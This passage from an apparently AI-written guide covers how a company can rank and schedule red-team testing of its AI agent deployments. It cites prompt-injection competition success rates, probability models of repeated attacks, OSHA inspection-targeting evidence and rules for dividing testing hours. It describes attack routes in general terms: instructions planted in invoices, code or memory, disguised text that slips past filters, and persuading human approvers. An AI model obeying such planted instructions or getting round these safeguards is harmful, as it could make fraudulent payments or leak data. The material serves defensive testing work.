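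Like AIVSS, the tree assumes a known flaw. This matters less for agents that read untrusted text, because SSVC counts a well-known method of exploitation as a public one, and hidden instructions are a well-known method against them. Such an agent should therefore start in the middle row, even before anyone has tested it.

US federal agencies now use a related scheme. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), ordered them in June 2026 to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to defer low-risk ones. CyberScoop lists four grounds for priority: the system is publicly exposed, attackers can fully automate the attack, they can take control of the system, or they are already exploiting the flaw. According to the security vendor Securin, CISA replaced two SSVC questions, about an organisation's mission and public well-being, with exposure, which is easier to establish. The change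 makes the results more consistent but leaves out much of the consequence, so a company that copied the scheme for AI would need to add it back.

### How often attacks on agents succeed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the largest public red teaming competition up to that time. The organisers (2025) had nearly 2,000 people attack 22 models in 44 simulated deployments during March and April 2025. The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. The published rates are higher because they count successes per session, and a session can include several attempts:

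| Type of failure | Attacker talks to the agent | Attacker plants text that the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted text worked nearly five times as often as direct conversation, and almost nine times as often for forbidden actions. The comparison is imperfect because participants chose which scenarios to attack and how, but it suggests that an exposure score should give more weight to untrusted content than to the number of people who can chat with an agent.

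*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that used only planted text. To win, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents using ordinary software tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

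These rates probably overstate how often real attackers would succeed. The participants could see the whole conversation before they planted their text, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for attacks that have only one turn to work. A real fraudster might not know which tools the payments agent has, but could send a second invoice after seeing what happened to the first.

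Newer models resist prompt injection much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers in one general test succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 5 acted as a browser agent, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. Anthropic describes another of its models, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an outside benchmark that tests resistance to planted text.

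Even a score of zero is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, if the 129 scenarios were independent. Attackers also respond to defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attacks adapted to a particular defence could get past published protections, and Dziemian and colleagues note that for some of those defences the previously reported attack success rate was zero.

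### Why likelihood levels off

A small chance of success becomes a large one with enough attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 63% over 1,000 attempts and 99% over 5,000. This p is plausible for a good current model. The Opus 5 result of 2.0% after 15 attempts implies a p of about one in 740, if the attempts were independent.

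The n in the formula is the number of attacks, not the number of runs. The payments agent handles 24,000 invoices a year, but if one in 100 is hostile, it faces 240 attacks. Using a guess of this kind for each deployment, and one in 1,000 for p, gives:

| Deployment | Attacks a year | Chance of at least one success | Chance if attacks double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | 5 | 0.5% | 1% |
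| Coding agent | 120 | 11% | 21% |
| Payments agent | 240 | 21% | 38% |
| Public chatbot | 6,000 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

Doubling the attacks doubles the likelihood at the bottom of this range but changes it very little at the top. The chatbot faces 25 times as many attacks as the payments agent, but its likelihood is less than five times as high. It therefore ranks below the payments agent if a successful attack on that agent would do more than five times as much harm as one on the chatbot. When two deployments both face thousands of attacks, their likelihoods are practically equal, so their order depends on consequence.

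The turning point depends on p. As a rough guide, likelihood reaches 95% when p × n is 3 and is nearly flat beyond that. If one attack in 100 succeeded, the payments agent would be close to that point, with a likelihood of 91%. A company that doesn't know whether p is one in 100 or one in 1,000 should not spend much effort counting attacks precisely. Three levels of exposure, as in SSVC, are probably enough.

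Only the chance of *at least one* success levels off as attacks increase. That chance is the right measure if the first success does most of the damage, as when someone steals the personnel files, or if the company notices the first success and shuts the deployment down. If each success does about the same damage and nobody notices, the expected loss keeps rising with every attack. About six attacks a year would then succeed against the chatbot, or about 60 if attacks increased tenfold.

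### When attempts are not independent

In practice, attempts resemble each other. An agent that ignores one forged invoice will probably ignore a second one that uses the same trick. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report success rates for single and repeated attempts, which make it possible to check the formula:

| Model and setting | First attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
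|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

The formula is close for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the risk for 100 or more, probably because an average rate mixes easy targets with hard ones. Suppose half of all deployments resist a certain kind of attack completely, and in the other half it works once in 500 attempts. The average rate is one in 1,000, so the formula gives a 99% chance that a deployment picked at random will fail within 5,000 attempts. The actual chance is about 50%, because nearly all of the weak half will have failed and none of the strong half.

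The later competition shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios. The formula predicts success in about 30 scenarios if attempts are spread evenly and every scenario is equally easy. Participants succeeded in 13, and some of the gap is because they spread their attempts unevenly.

The likelihood of a successful attack levels off as attacks increase, but often well below 100%, and at a different point for each deployment. The design can affect that point more than the number of attacks does. VentureBeat reports that 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a screen, the likelihood reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards. Consequence should therefore decide the order only between heavily attacked deployments with similar defences. For the others, the company has to find out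 which ones are hard to break, and testing can show that better than counting attacks can.

Dependence has a second effect that makes matters worse, because an attack that works once tends to keep working. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had beaten the more robust models, and at least half succeeded again on the same model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the hardest target, also worked on other models 44–81% of the time. With only small changes, participants used one template in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

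A company whose deployments share a model could go a year without incidents and then have one attack method work against its chatbot, coding agent and payments agent within a week. When testers or outsiders find a successful attack on one deployment, the company should raise the exposure score of every other deployment that the attack could reach.

### Failures that need no attacker

An agent can also pay the wrong amount because it misread an invoice, which can happen on any run, not just hostile ones. If the payments agent misreads one amount in 10,000, it will make an average of 2.4 errors a year across its 24,000 invoices, with a 91% chance of at least one. That probability is more than four times the chance of a successful attack in the earlier table, although a random error will usually cost less than a payment arranged by a thief.

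Errors of this kind are the closest thing an AI deployment has to a generic failure frequency. Nobody is choosing the target, so past rates are a reasonable guide to future ones as long as the model and its work stay the same. Companies with similar agents could pool their counts. But rare errors are hard to measure. A clerk who rechecked 1,000 of these invoices would have about a 90% chance of finding no errors. Errors can also cluster, for instance when a large supplier changes its invoice layout and the agent misreads all of that supplier's invoices.

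The company should score the likelihood of an attack separately from the likelihood of an accident, because one can be high when the other is low. An internal agent that deletes old files a thousand times a day may read nothing that an outsider wrote. Its exposure to attack is small, and it would get a lenient grade under both the Rule of Two and SSVC, but it has many chances to delete the wrong file.

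### Models that estimate likelihood

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, estimates the harm from attacks. For each scenario, the method multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. The researchers designed it for severe risks from general-purpose models, such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons, and have tested it mostly on cyberattacks.

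A company could apply the same structure to the payments agent. Suppose 20 groups each send 12 forged invoices a year. Half of the invoices reach the agent, it accepts 2% of those, and the bank's checks miss one in ten of the payments that follow. The chance that a forged invoice succeeds is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. With 240 attempts a year and a loss of $50,000 for each one that succeeds, the expected loss is $12,000 a year.

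Few of these inputs come from data. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess and a range for each factor, then let them discuss their reasons and revise their estimates. They draw random values from the ranges many times to get a distribution of results. They also explore using language models as additional estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. They acknowledge that the results are hard to validate because there is little data on harm that AI has caused.

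If the number of groups, the attempts per group and the chance of success could each be three times too high or too low, the payments agent's expected loss could be anywhere from about $440 to $324,000 a year. The extremes are unlikely because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction, but a range that wide could put the agent almost anywhere in a ranking.

Cox's objection also applies to this model, because it treats the number of attempts as an input, although attackers may send more invoices once they hear that a competitor's agent paid one. The company can partly allow for this by rerunning the model for each defence it is considering, with new guesses about how attackers would respond.

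Murray and colleagues argue that building such a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it can reveal a step on which the whole attack depends. In the example, the bank's checks stop nine out of ten fraudulent payments, but that figure is a guess. If the checks stopped none, the expected loss would rise from $12,000 to $120,000 a year, so it would be worth finding out whether they work before refining the other estimates.

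## Turning scores into testing hours

The scores for consequence and exposure show which deployments could do the most harm and which are easiest to attack, but the company still has to decide where its two testers should work next. A good rule is to give the next hour of testing to the deployment where the company expects that hour to prevent the most harm. This may not be the deployment with the highest risk, because earlier tests may already have found most of that deployment's weaknesses.

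### What an hour of testing can prevent

Testing prevents harm only if the testers find a weakness and someone then fixes it. The benefit of an hour therefore depends on three estimates:

benefit of the next hour = expected loss × share of that loss the hour would uncover × chance of a fix

Suppose the company expects that, without testing, weaknesses would cost it $100,000 a year in the payments agent and $80,000 in the coding agent. The testers spent 60 hours on the payments agent last month, so another hour there would uncover weaknesses responsible for about 0.6% of its expected loss. An hour on the coding agent, which has a new credential, would uncover weaknesses responsible for 2%. If the owners fix nine problems in ten, the hour is worth $540 on the payments agent and $1,440 on the coding agent.

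If the coding team fixes only one problem in four, an hour of testing its agent is worth $400, and the testers would do better to return to the payments agent. Moving them leaves the coding agent as dangerous as before, so the company should also restrict that agent's permissions until its owners catch up with repairs.

### Evidence from workplace inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) provides unusually good evidence on how to choose inspection targets. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, one OSHA programme listed the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates each year. Many local offices could not visit every workplace on their part of the list, so software randomly chose which ones to inspect.

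*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared workplaces that the software selected for inspection with those it did not. Because the selection was random, a later difference in injuries probably came from the inspections. The randomised sample had 16,141 cases from the 2001–2010 lists. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%.

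They then estimated what the same number of inspections would have achieved at other workplaces. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results:

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries averted, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Actual programme: high injury rate two years earlier, then a random draw | 1.0 |
| Worst injury records over four years | 1.9 |
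| Most injuries predicted by a machine learning model | 2.1 |
| Largest reduction in injuries predicted by a model | 2.2 |

Choosing the places where inspections would help most worked best, but only slightly. Most of the gain came from better estimates of where injuries would happen, and a simple four-year average provided most of that improvement. A single year's injury rate can be high by chance. Similarly, a company should hesitate to move an agent to the top of the testing list because of one minor incident.

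Two features of the programme probably made the last two rules look more alike than they would for AI. OSHA generally dropped workplaces that had received a full inspection in the past two or three years, which removed most of the high-risk targets where another visit would add little. It also gave each workplace either one inspection or none, so it never had to decide whether a hundredth hour at one site was worth more than a first hour at another. A red team has to consider both how much a deployment has already been tested and how many more hours to give it.

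To check whether OSHA could have used these rules at the time, Johnson and colleagues trained the models on the 2001–2006 lists and applied them to the 2007–2010 lists. The benefits were similar to those from models that used all the years. A company has too few deployments to train such a model, but it can approximate one by ranking its deployments on expected harm and then lowering the rank of those it has tested recently.

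The size of the effect is less certain than the 9% figure implies. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, from the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the researchers' pre-specified analysis found only 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection over four years. That result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The estimate is probably too low, because it doesn't adjust for the 24% of passed-over workplaces that OSHA inspected in the next three years. Even so, at the researchers' figure of about $53,500 per serious injury, preventing 0.8 injuries is worth about $43,000, nearly 13 times the cost of an inspection. The comparison of targeting rules is also an estimate, since OSHA has not tried the alternatives in a randomised trial.

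### Dividing 150 hours among three deployments

A small example shows how the rule divides a fixed number of hours. Deployments A, B and C have avoidable losses of 100, 40 and 10, in thousands of dollars. (Avoidable loss is the expected loss that testing and repair could prevent.) Suppose the share that testers have found after h hours is:

1 − exp(−0.02h)

With this curve, testers find half of the avoidable loss in the first 35 hours and half of what remains in the next 35. The first hour of testing prevents a loss of about 2.0 at A, 0.8 at B and 0.2 at C, so the testers should start with A. After 46 hours, A's remaining loss has fallen to 40, the same as B's, and they should then split their time equally between the two.

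With 150 hours, A gets about 98 and B about 52, which leaves a loss of about 14 to find in each. That is more than C's 10, so C gets no hours. C would get time only if the testers had more than about 184 hours.

This split averts a loss of 111.8. Dividing the hours in proportion to the losses (100, 40 and 10) averts 110.3, which is almost as good. The difference is much larger if someone has misjudged C, and its avoidable loss is really 100:

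| Plan for the 150 hours | Loss averted if the scores are right | Loss averted if C's true loss is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best split by the scores: 98, 52 and 0 | 111.8 | 111.8 |
| Proportional split: 100, 40 and 10 | 110.3 | 126.6 |
| Ten hours on C first, then the best split given what they reveal | 110.6 | Up to 158.7 |

Giving every deployment a minimum number of testing hours therefore does little harm when the scores are right and helps considerably when they are wrong. The proportional split does 1.5 worse in the first case and 14.8 better in the second, so it is the better of the two fixed plans if there is more than about a 9% chance that C's true loss is 100. Few companies could be about 91% sure of a score that nobody has checked against incidents.

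The last row shows the value of doing the short test early. If ten hours on C reveal its true loss, the testers can move some of their remaining hours there. They may not learn that much in ten hours, so 158.7 is a maximum.

The rule will give C some time if C's score accounts for uncertainty about the loss. With a 5% chance that the loss is 100 and a 95% chance that it is 10, the expected loss is 14.5, just enough for C to get a few minutes of testing. The score should therefore be an average over the plausible cases, not just the most likely one.

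The smooth curve is a simplification. Testers may find nothing in a well-built system for two weeks and then discover a way to take it over. A company can replace the 0.02 with its own figure by recording how many hours of testing came before each serious finding.

### The list, the floor and the tiers

The procedure starts with an inventory, because a deployment missing from the list gets no testing hours, however well the listed ones are scored. OSHA's programme for targeting worksite inspections had this weakness. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found in *OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting Program Has Limitations on Targeting and Inspecting High-Risk Worksites* (2012) that the programme left out some of the industries and worksites with the most serious injuries.

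Narayanan and Nagaraj propose building the inventory automatically. Software scans the files that configure each agent, on a schedule and whenever someone changes them, and records the model, tools, instructions and dependencies. An agent without a valid entry cannot run. This works well if engineers configure all their agents in those files, but it will miss any agent that an employee sets up in an outside service. The company can find some of these by checking its bills and lists of active credentials.

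The next step is to set the lowest tier each deployment can occupy, using the consequence score that assumes every safeguard fails. This prevents an untested approval step from lowering the tier, as one did for the wire-transfer agent. Safeguards that have passed a test can still reduce the estimate of avoidable loss, and therefore the testing hours assigned beyond the minimum.

Tiers are useful because they settle the response before anyone is under pressure to release a product. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, define them as categories of expected harm, each with responses fixed in advance, and recommend reclassifying a system at set points in its life. They were writing about the most advanced AI models, but a company could use the same approach for deployments. The minimums below are a matter of judgement:

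| Tier | Deployments that belong there | Minimum testing |
|---|---|---|
| High | Could take a serious irreversible action or expose very sensitive data if safeguards failed | Quick screen after every significant change; deep test before release and once a year |
| Medium | Could disrupt the company's work or expose internal data, but people could put most of it right | Quick screen after every significant change; deep test if the screen is worrying or unclear |
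| Low | Could do little lasting harm even if safeguards failed | Quick screen before release and twice a year; a chance of random selection |

Suppose the company grows to 100 deployments and its two testers have about 90 working weeks a year between them. Screening each deployment twice a year, at half a day each time, takes 20 weeks. If they keep nine weeks for random tests, they have 61 weeks left, enough for about 20 deep tests of three weeks each.

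If 40 deployments belong in the high tier but the company has time to test only 20, it could hire outside testers, delay some releases, or remove permissions that the agents don't need so that some of them belong in a lower tier. Raising the tier's minimum score until only 20 deployments qualify would hide the shortage of testing hours without reducing the danger.

### A quick screen before a deep test

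A tester can save time by starting with a quick test and running a longer one only if the result calls for it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for regulators enforcing the EU's AI Act. EU law requires proportionate measures, so regulators should not demand a burdensome evaluation if a lighter one is at least as informative.

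Their example is the risk that a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three sets of tests. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which pieces of code contain planted flaws. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, but evaluators have to set up several systems. CyberGym uses many more flaws without showing the model which code contains them, and appears to cost the most.

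A model that clearly fails the easy test is unlikely to succeed at the real task, so the evaluators can stop there. Passing is only a weak sign of danger because the test gives the model so much help. If the model passes or the result is unclear, the evaluators move to harder tests until they are confident enough in their estimate.

A red team learns much more when a simple, well-known attack succeeds than when it fails. Real attackers could use an attack that works, but if it fails, a skilled attacker would try something better. A bad result from a quick screen can therefore move a deployment up the list straight away, but a good result should lower the deployment's estimate only a little, and never below its floor.

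Suppose three in ten agents like the payments agent have a serious weakness, and the screen finds half of these weaknesses with no false alarms. After a clean screen, the chance that the payments agent has one falls from 30% to about 18%, which reduces an avoidable loss of 100 to 59. The agent would still rank ahead of a deployment with an avoidable loss of 40, so it still needs a deep test.

Screening is now fast. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an automated system that made 7,727 attempts on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, without anyone writing code. The system in *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) tests agents from only a basic description and creates more than 100 test cases per risk type. AI judges give the first scores, and human experts review the critical findings. That review will probably take more of the testers' half-day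 than the attacks do.

A screen for an agent must examine its actions as well as its words. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent can reply politely while sending private data out through a tool. A test that checks only the text would pass it. Companies can also run an agent in "shadow mode", which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends before release. The agent receives real inputs, but the software blocks anything it tries to write, send or change. A week of real invoices could show that the payments agent misreads one supplier's layout before the mistake costs money. This test would show less about attacks, since few of those invoices may be hostile.

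### Spending the hours within one test

Once a deep test begins, the testers have to choose which attacks to try first. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studied this choice with a library of 30 known attacks and a limit of five attempts for each harmful request. The researchers compared four ways of ordering the attacks. The table gives the share of requests on which an attack succeeded against GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, with and without a separate filter to detect harmful text:

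| How the scheduler ordered the attacks | Model alone | Model with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| By past success rates | 77% | 19% |
| By past rates, updated with results from earlier requests | 78% | 25% |
| By past rates and a language model's judgement of which attacks suit the request | 79% | 28% |
| By all three | 80% | 35% |

Past success rates were an excellent guide to attacking the model alone, where trying attacks in random order succeeded on only 19% of requests. Adding the filter made those rates much less useful. The attack with the best record dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the most effective. Updating the order during the test helped most when the filter was in place.

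The red team can work the same way without special software. It can start on the payments agent with attacks that have worked against similar agents, review the results at the end of each day, and drop attacks that keep failing. It should also spend some time on attacks with little track record. One of the study's schedulers does this by drawing a plausible success rate at random for each attack and trying the attack with the highest rate first, so uncertain attacks are sometimes tried.

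The experiment ended each trial at the first success, which suits a comparison of schedules but not a product test. The company wants to find every practical route to a fraudulent payment, since fixing one may leave the others open. The experiment also measured harmful answers from models rather than harmful actions by agents, so its percentages are weak evidence about the payments agent.

A deep test should also attack the safeguards the company relies on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests checking whether disguised text can get past an input filter, whether an attacker can stay just below the level that triggers an automatic shutdown, and whether someone can talk the human approver into agreeing. For the payments agent, this means including the clerk in the test.

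Testers should stop work on a deployment when an hour spent on another would prevent more harm. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a testing tool that has rules for when to go deeper and when to stop, and reports its effort as the number of conversations it used. Similarly, recording hours and findings would help a red team judge when its next hour is likely to be wasted.

### Testing a shared model once

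The company's four deployments use the same model, so an hour spent testing the model can help all of them. Suppose that hour would prevent losses of $300 each at the payments agent and the coding agent, $200 at the document search and $100 at the chatbot. The $900 total is more than the earlier estimate of $540 for another hour on the payments agent alone, but less than the $1,440 for an hour on the coding agent.

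Testers can check the model for weaknesses that do not depend on a particular tool. For example, they can test whether it obeys instructions hidden in a document, and in which languages or formats. They can save the successful attacks and try them on every deployment. They should choose weaknesses that could do harm in at least one deployment. Sinha and colleagues relay the criticism that research on getting models to break their rules often pursues slightly higher success rates and pays too little attention to what would happen after an attack succeeds.

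The testers still have to examine several things separately in each deployment:

- Whether planted text can make the agent misuse its own tools.
- Whether the bank, database or other outside system enforces the limits in the agent's record.
- Whether the filters and approval steps work, including the people who do the approving.
- Whether an attacker can plant something in its memory or data that affects later work.
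- Whether it can pass a harmful output to another agent that trusts it.

These checks are needed because the four deployments could still fail even if the model passes testing on its own. In the attack scheduling study, adding only a filter to the same model changed which attacks worked best.

### Random tests and corrected scores

Random tests, like sample checks in plants, can show whether the low scores are right. Without them, a company may draw the wrong conclusions even about the deployments it tests. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) examines this problem in insurance, where companies usually investigate the claims that their models rate most suspicious. A model trained only on those investigations can remain wrong about which claims are fraudulent, because the frauds it missed never enter its training data. The study recommends choosing claims at random,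 with more suspicious claims having a higher chance of selection.

Tax authorities have the same difficulty. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wants its audits to recover as much unpaid tax as possible, but it also needs to know how much tax goes unpaid across the population. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) used IRS audit data to test ways of doing both. Even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias in the population estimate. The paper's own method guarantees an unbiased estimate by weighting each audited taxpayer by the inverse of their chance of selection.

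A company can do this calculation by hand. Suppose it deep-tests all ten of its high-tier deployments and a random nine of the other 90, and finds serious weaknesses in six of the ten and two of the nine. Each of the nine had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so the two weak ones represent about 20. The estimate for all hundred deployments is therefore 26, whereas applying the raw rate of eight in 19 would give 42. With only nine lower-tier tests, the true figure could easily be half or double the estimate, but the company now knows that most of its weak deployments are probably in the lower tiers.

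This doesn't show that the tiers are wrong, since a weakness in the chatbot may do little harm. The tiers would be wrong if the random tests repeatedly revealed ways to cause serious damage. A tenth of the hours seems a reasonable starting point for random tests. The company could reduce that share if the tests repeatedly reveal nothing serious, or increase it if the results are surprising.

To learn from the results, assessors need to predict the likely weakness, how far an attacker could get, and how likely the attack is to succeed, and write this down before each test. Afterwards they can correct the part of the score that was wrong. If the testers got a large payment through without the clerk, the assessor removes the credit given for the approval step. If they found an unrecorded credential, the assessor recalculates consequence for that agent and checks how the credential came to be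 missing from other records. If agents with high exposure scores are no easier to attack than the rest, the company should change how it scores exposure for all agents.

Red team results can correct the company's estimate of whether an attack is possible. The company needs records of real attacks and incidents to correct its estimates of how many criminals will try the attack and what it will lose.

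### When to test again

A test report should state what would make it out of date. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors list such conditions, including further training of the model, a change in the system's components, or a new context of use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends releasing a new version only once it passes automated reruns of past attacks. A company that does both can respond quickly to most changes and save its testers' time for the important ones.

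| What changes | Immediate response | When to call in the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Rerun saved attacks and the quick screen on every deployment that uses it | An attack works that previously failed |
| Tools or permissions | Recalculate consequence | The agent enters a higher tier or gains a new irreversible action |
| Instructions or approval steps | Rerun saved attacks | A safeguard has gone or no longer works |
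| Users or data sources | Recalculate exposure | Outsiders can now put text in front of the agent |
| Public knowledge of attacks | Try the new method on similar deployments | The method works on any of them |
| Nothing | Keep to the minimum for the tier | The last deep test has reached its time limit |

The time limit is necessary because a company may miss a change, and attackers learn new methods even when the deployment stays the same. Bank ratings lost much of their value after about two quarters, and agents can change faster than banks. A company could also keep a separate list of deployments that are steadily gaining users or permissions, as OSHA now does for workplaces with high injury rates that have risen each year.

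A change made by the model's supplier may be the hardest to notice. Narayanan and Nagaraj have their software check with the supplier which model version is running, hourly for high-tier agents, daily for the middle tier and weekly for the lowest. It also compares each agent's instructions with the approved copy. When the model changes, they would suspend the agent until it passes its tests again, and they would allow no exceptions in the upper two tiers.

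Suspending an agent that makes payments is sensible, but suspending a hundred agents at once because a supplier updated the model without notice could be very disruptive. If the supplier allows it, the company can stay on the old version while it runs the saved attacks against the new one. A pass shows only that the old attacks still fail, so high-tier agents should also get a fresh screen.

### Owners who understate permissions

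Once a high score brings delays and scrutiny, a deployment's owner has a reason to report a low one. They may leave out a credential, describe an irreversible action as reversible, or claim that a person checks every output. Staufer and colleagues note that companies in many fields have strong incentives to game their audits, and teams within a company have similar incentives.

OSHA relies on injury figures from employers, so it has had to plan for false or missing reports. Under OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), inspectors visit a random sample of workplaces with low reported injury rates to check the data. They also visit a random sample of workplaces that sent no report, so that employers cannot avoid inspection by not reporting. Johnson and colleagues report that OSHA used to compare a random sample of reports with employers' own injury logs and issue large fines for false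 ones. These audits found little misreporting, although workers may not have told their employers about every injury.

A company can copy all three measures by treating a blank entry as the worst case, checking a random sample of low-scoring records against the systems that grant access, and putting any deployment with a seriously false record in the high tier. If it checks a tenth of the low-tier records each quarter, an owner who hides a credential has about a 34% chance of getting caught within a year. These checks are quick, so the company could run them automatically on every deployment.

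Owners also need an honest way to lower their score. If removing a credential takes a deployment out of the high tier within a day, many owners will remove the credential rather than hide it. Some may instead split a powerful agent into several that each fall below the floor. The map of connections between agents should reveal this if the company scores agents working toward the same payment or release as one deployment.

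Testers can distort the ranking too. Conversable Economist describes how the Internal Revenue Service audits many low-income people because mistakes in their claims are easy to prove. Ten audits of very rich people might find nothing in nine cases and $500,000 in the tenth, which is a poor success rate but a good use of time. A red team judged by its number of findings will likewise prefer badly built chatbots to well-guarded payment systems. Managers should judge it by the harm its findings prevented, and credit thorough tests that found nothing.

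### The procedure applied to the four deployments

Suppose the inventory is complete and the two testers have 150 hours between them, about two weeks each, to test the company's four deployments. The floor puts three of them in the high tier: the payments agent because its payments are irreversible, the coding agent because it reaches into every product, and the document search because of the personnel files. The public chatbot goes in the low tier.

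The testers spend ten hours attacking the shared model and save the attacks that work. They then spend five hours on each deployment, checking its true permissions and running the quick screen. They set aside another ten hours for a deployment that they will draw by lot. That leaves 110 hours for deep tests, which they divide using the curve from the earlier example. The losses are invented and in thousands of dollars:

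| Deployment | Avoidable loss after screening | Deep-test hours | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 80 | 65 | The new credential, instructions hidden in public code, the engineer's review |
| Document search | 40 | 30 | Instructions hidden in contracts, employees' access to each other's files |
| Payments agent | 30 | 15 | The payment limit, the clerk, false notes about suppliers in its memory |
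| Public chatbot | 10 | 0 | None beyond the screen, unless the lot picks it |

The payments agent began with an avoidable loss of 100, the highest of the four. Last month's 60-hour test found the problems behind about 70% of that loss, and the owners have fixed them. The agent therefore gets fewer deep-test hours than the document search, though it still has the highest consequence and stays in the high tier. The chatbot gets no deep-test hours, even though it faces the most attacks. Its screen should cover both hostile users and users in distress, and a bad result there would bring in a specialist.

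Suppose the supplier releases a new version of the model just before the deep tests start. The company reruns its saved attacks, and the payments agent now accepts a forged invoice that it used to reject. Last month's result is now weak evidence, so the testers reset the avoidable loss to 100 and divide the 110 hours again. The payments agent gets 56, the coding agent 44 and the document search 10.

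The company might need to spend less time testing the payments agent if it asked the bank to reject every payment above $1,000 that lacks the clerk's approval, and had the testers confirm that the limit holds. If the limit cut the agent's avoidable loss to 15, the agent would get no further deep-test hours for now under the rule. The coding agent would get about 72 hours and the document search about 38, minus the time the testers spent checking the limit.
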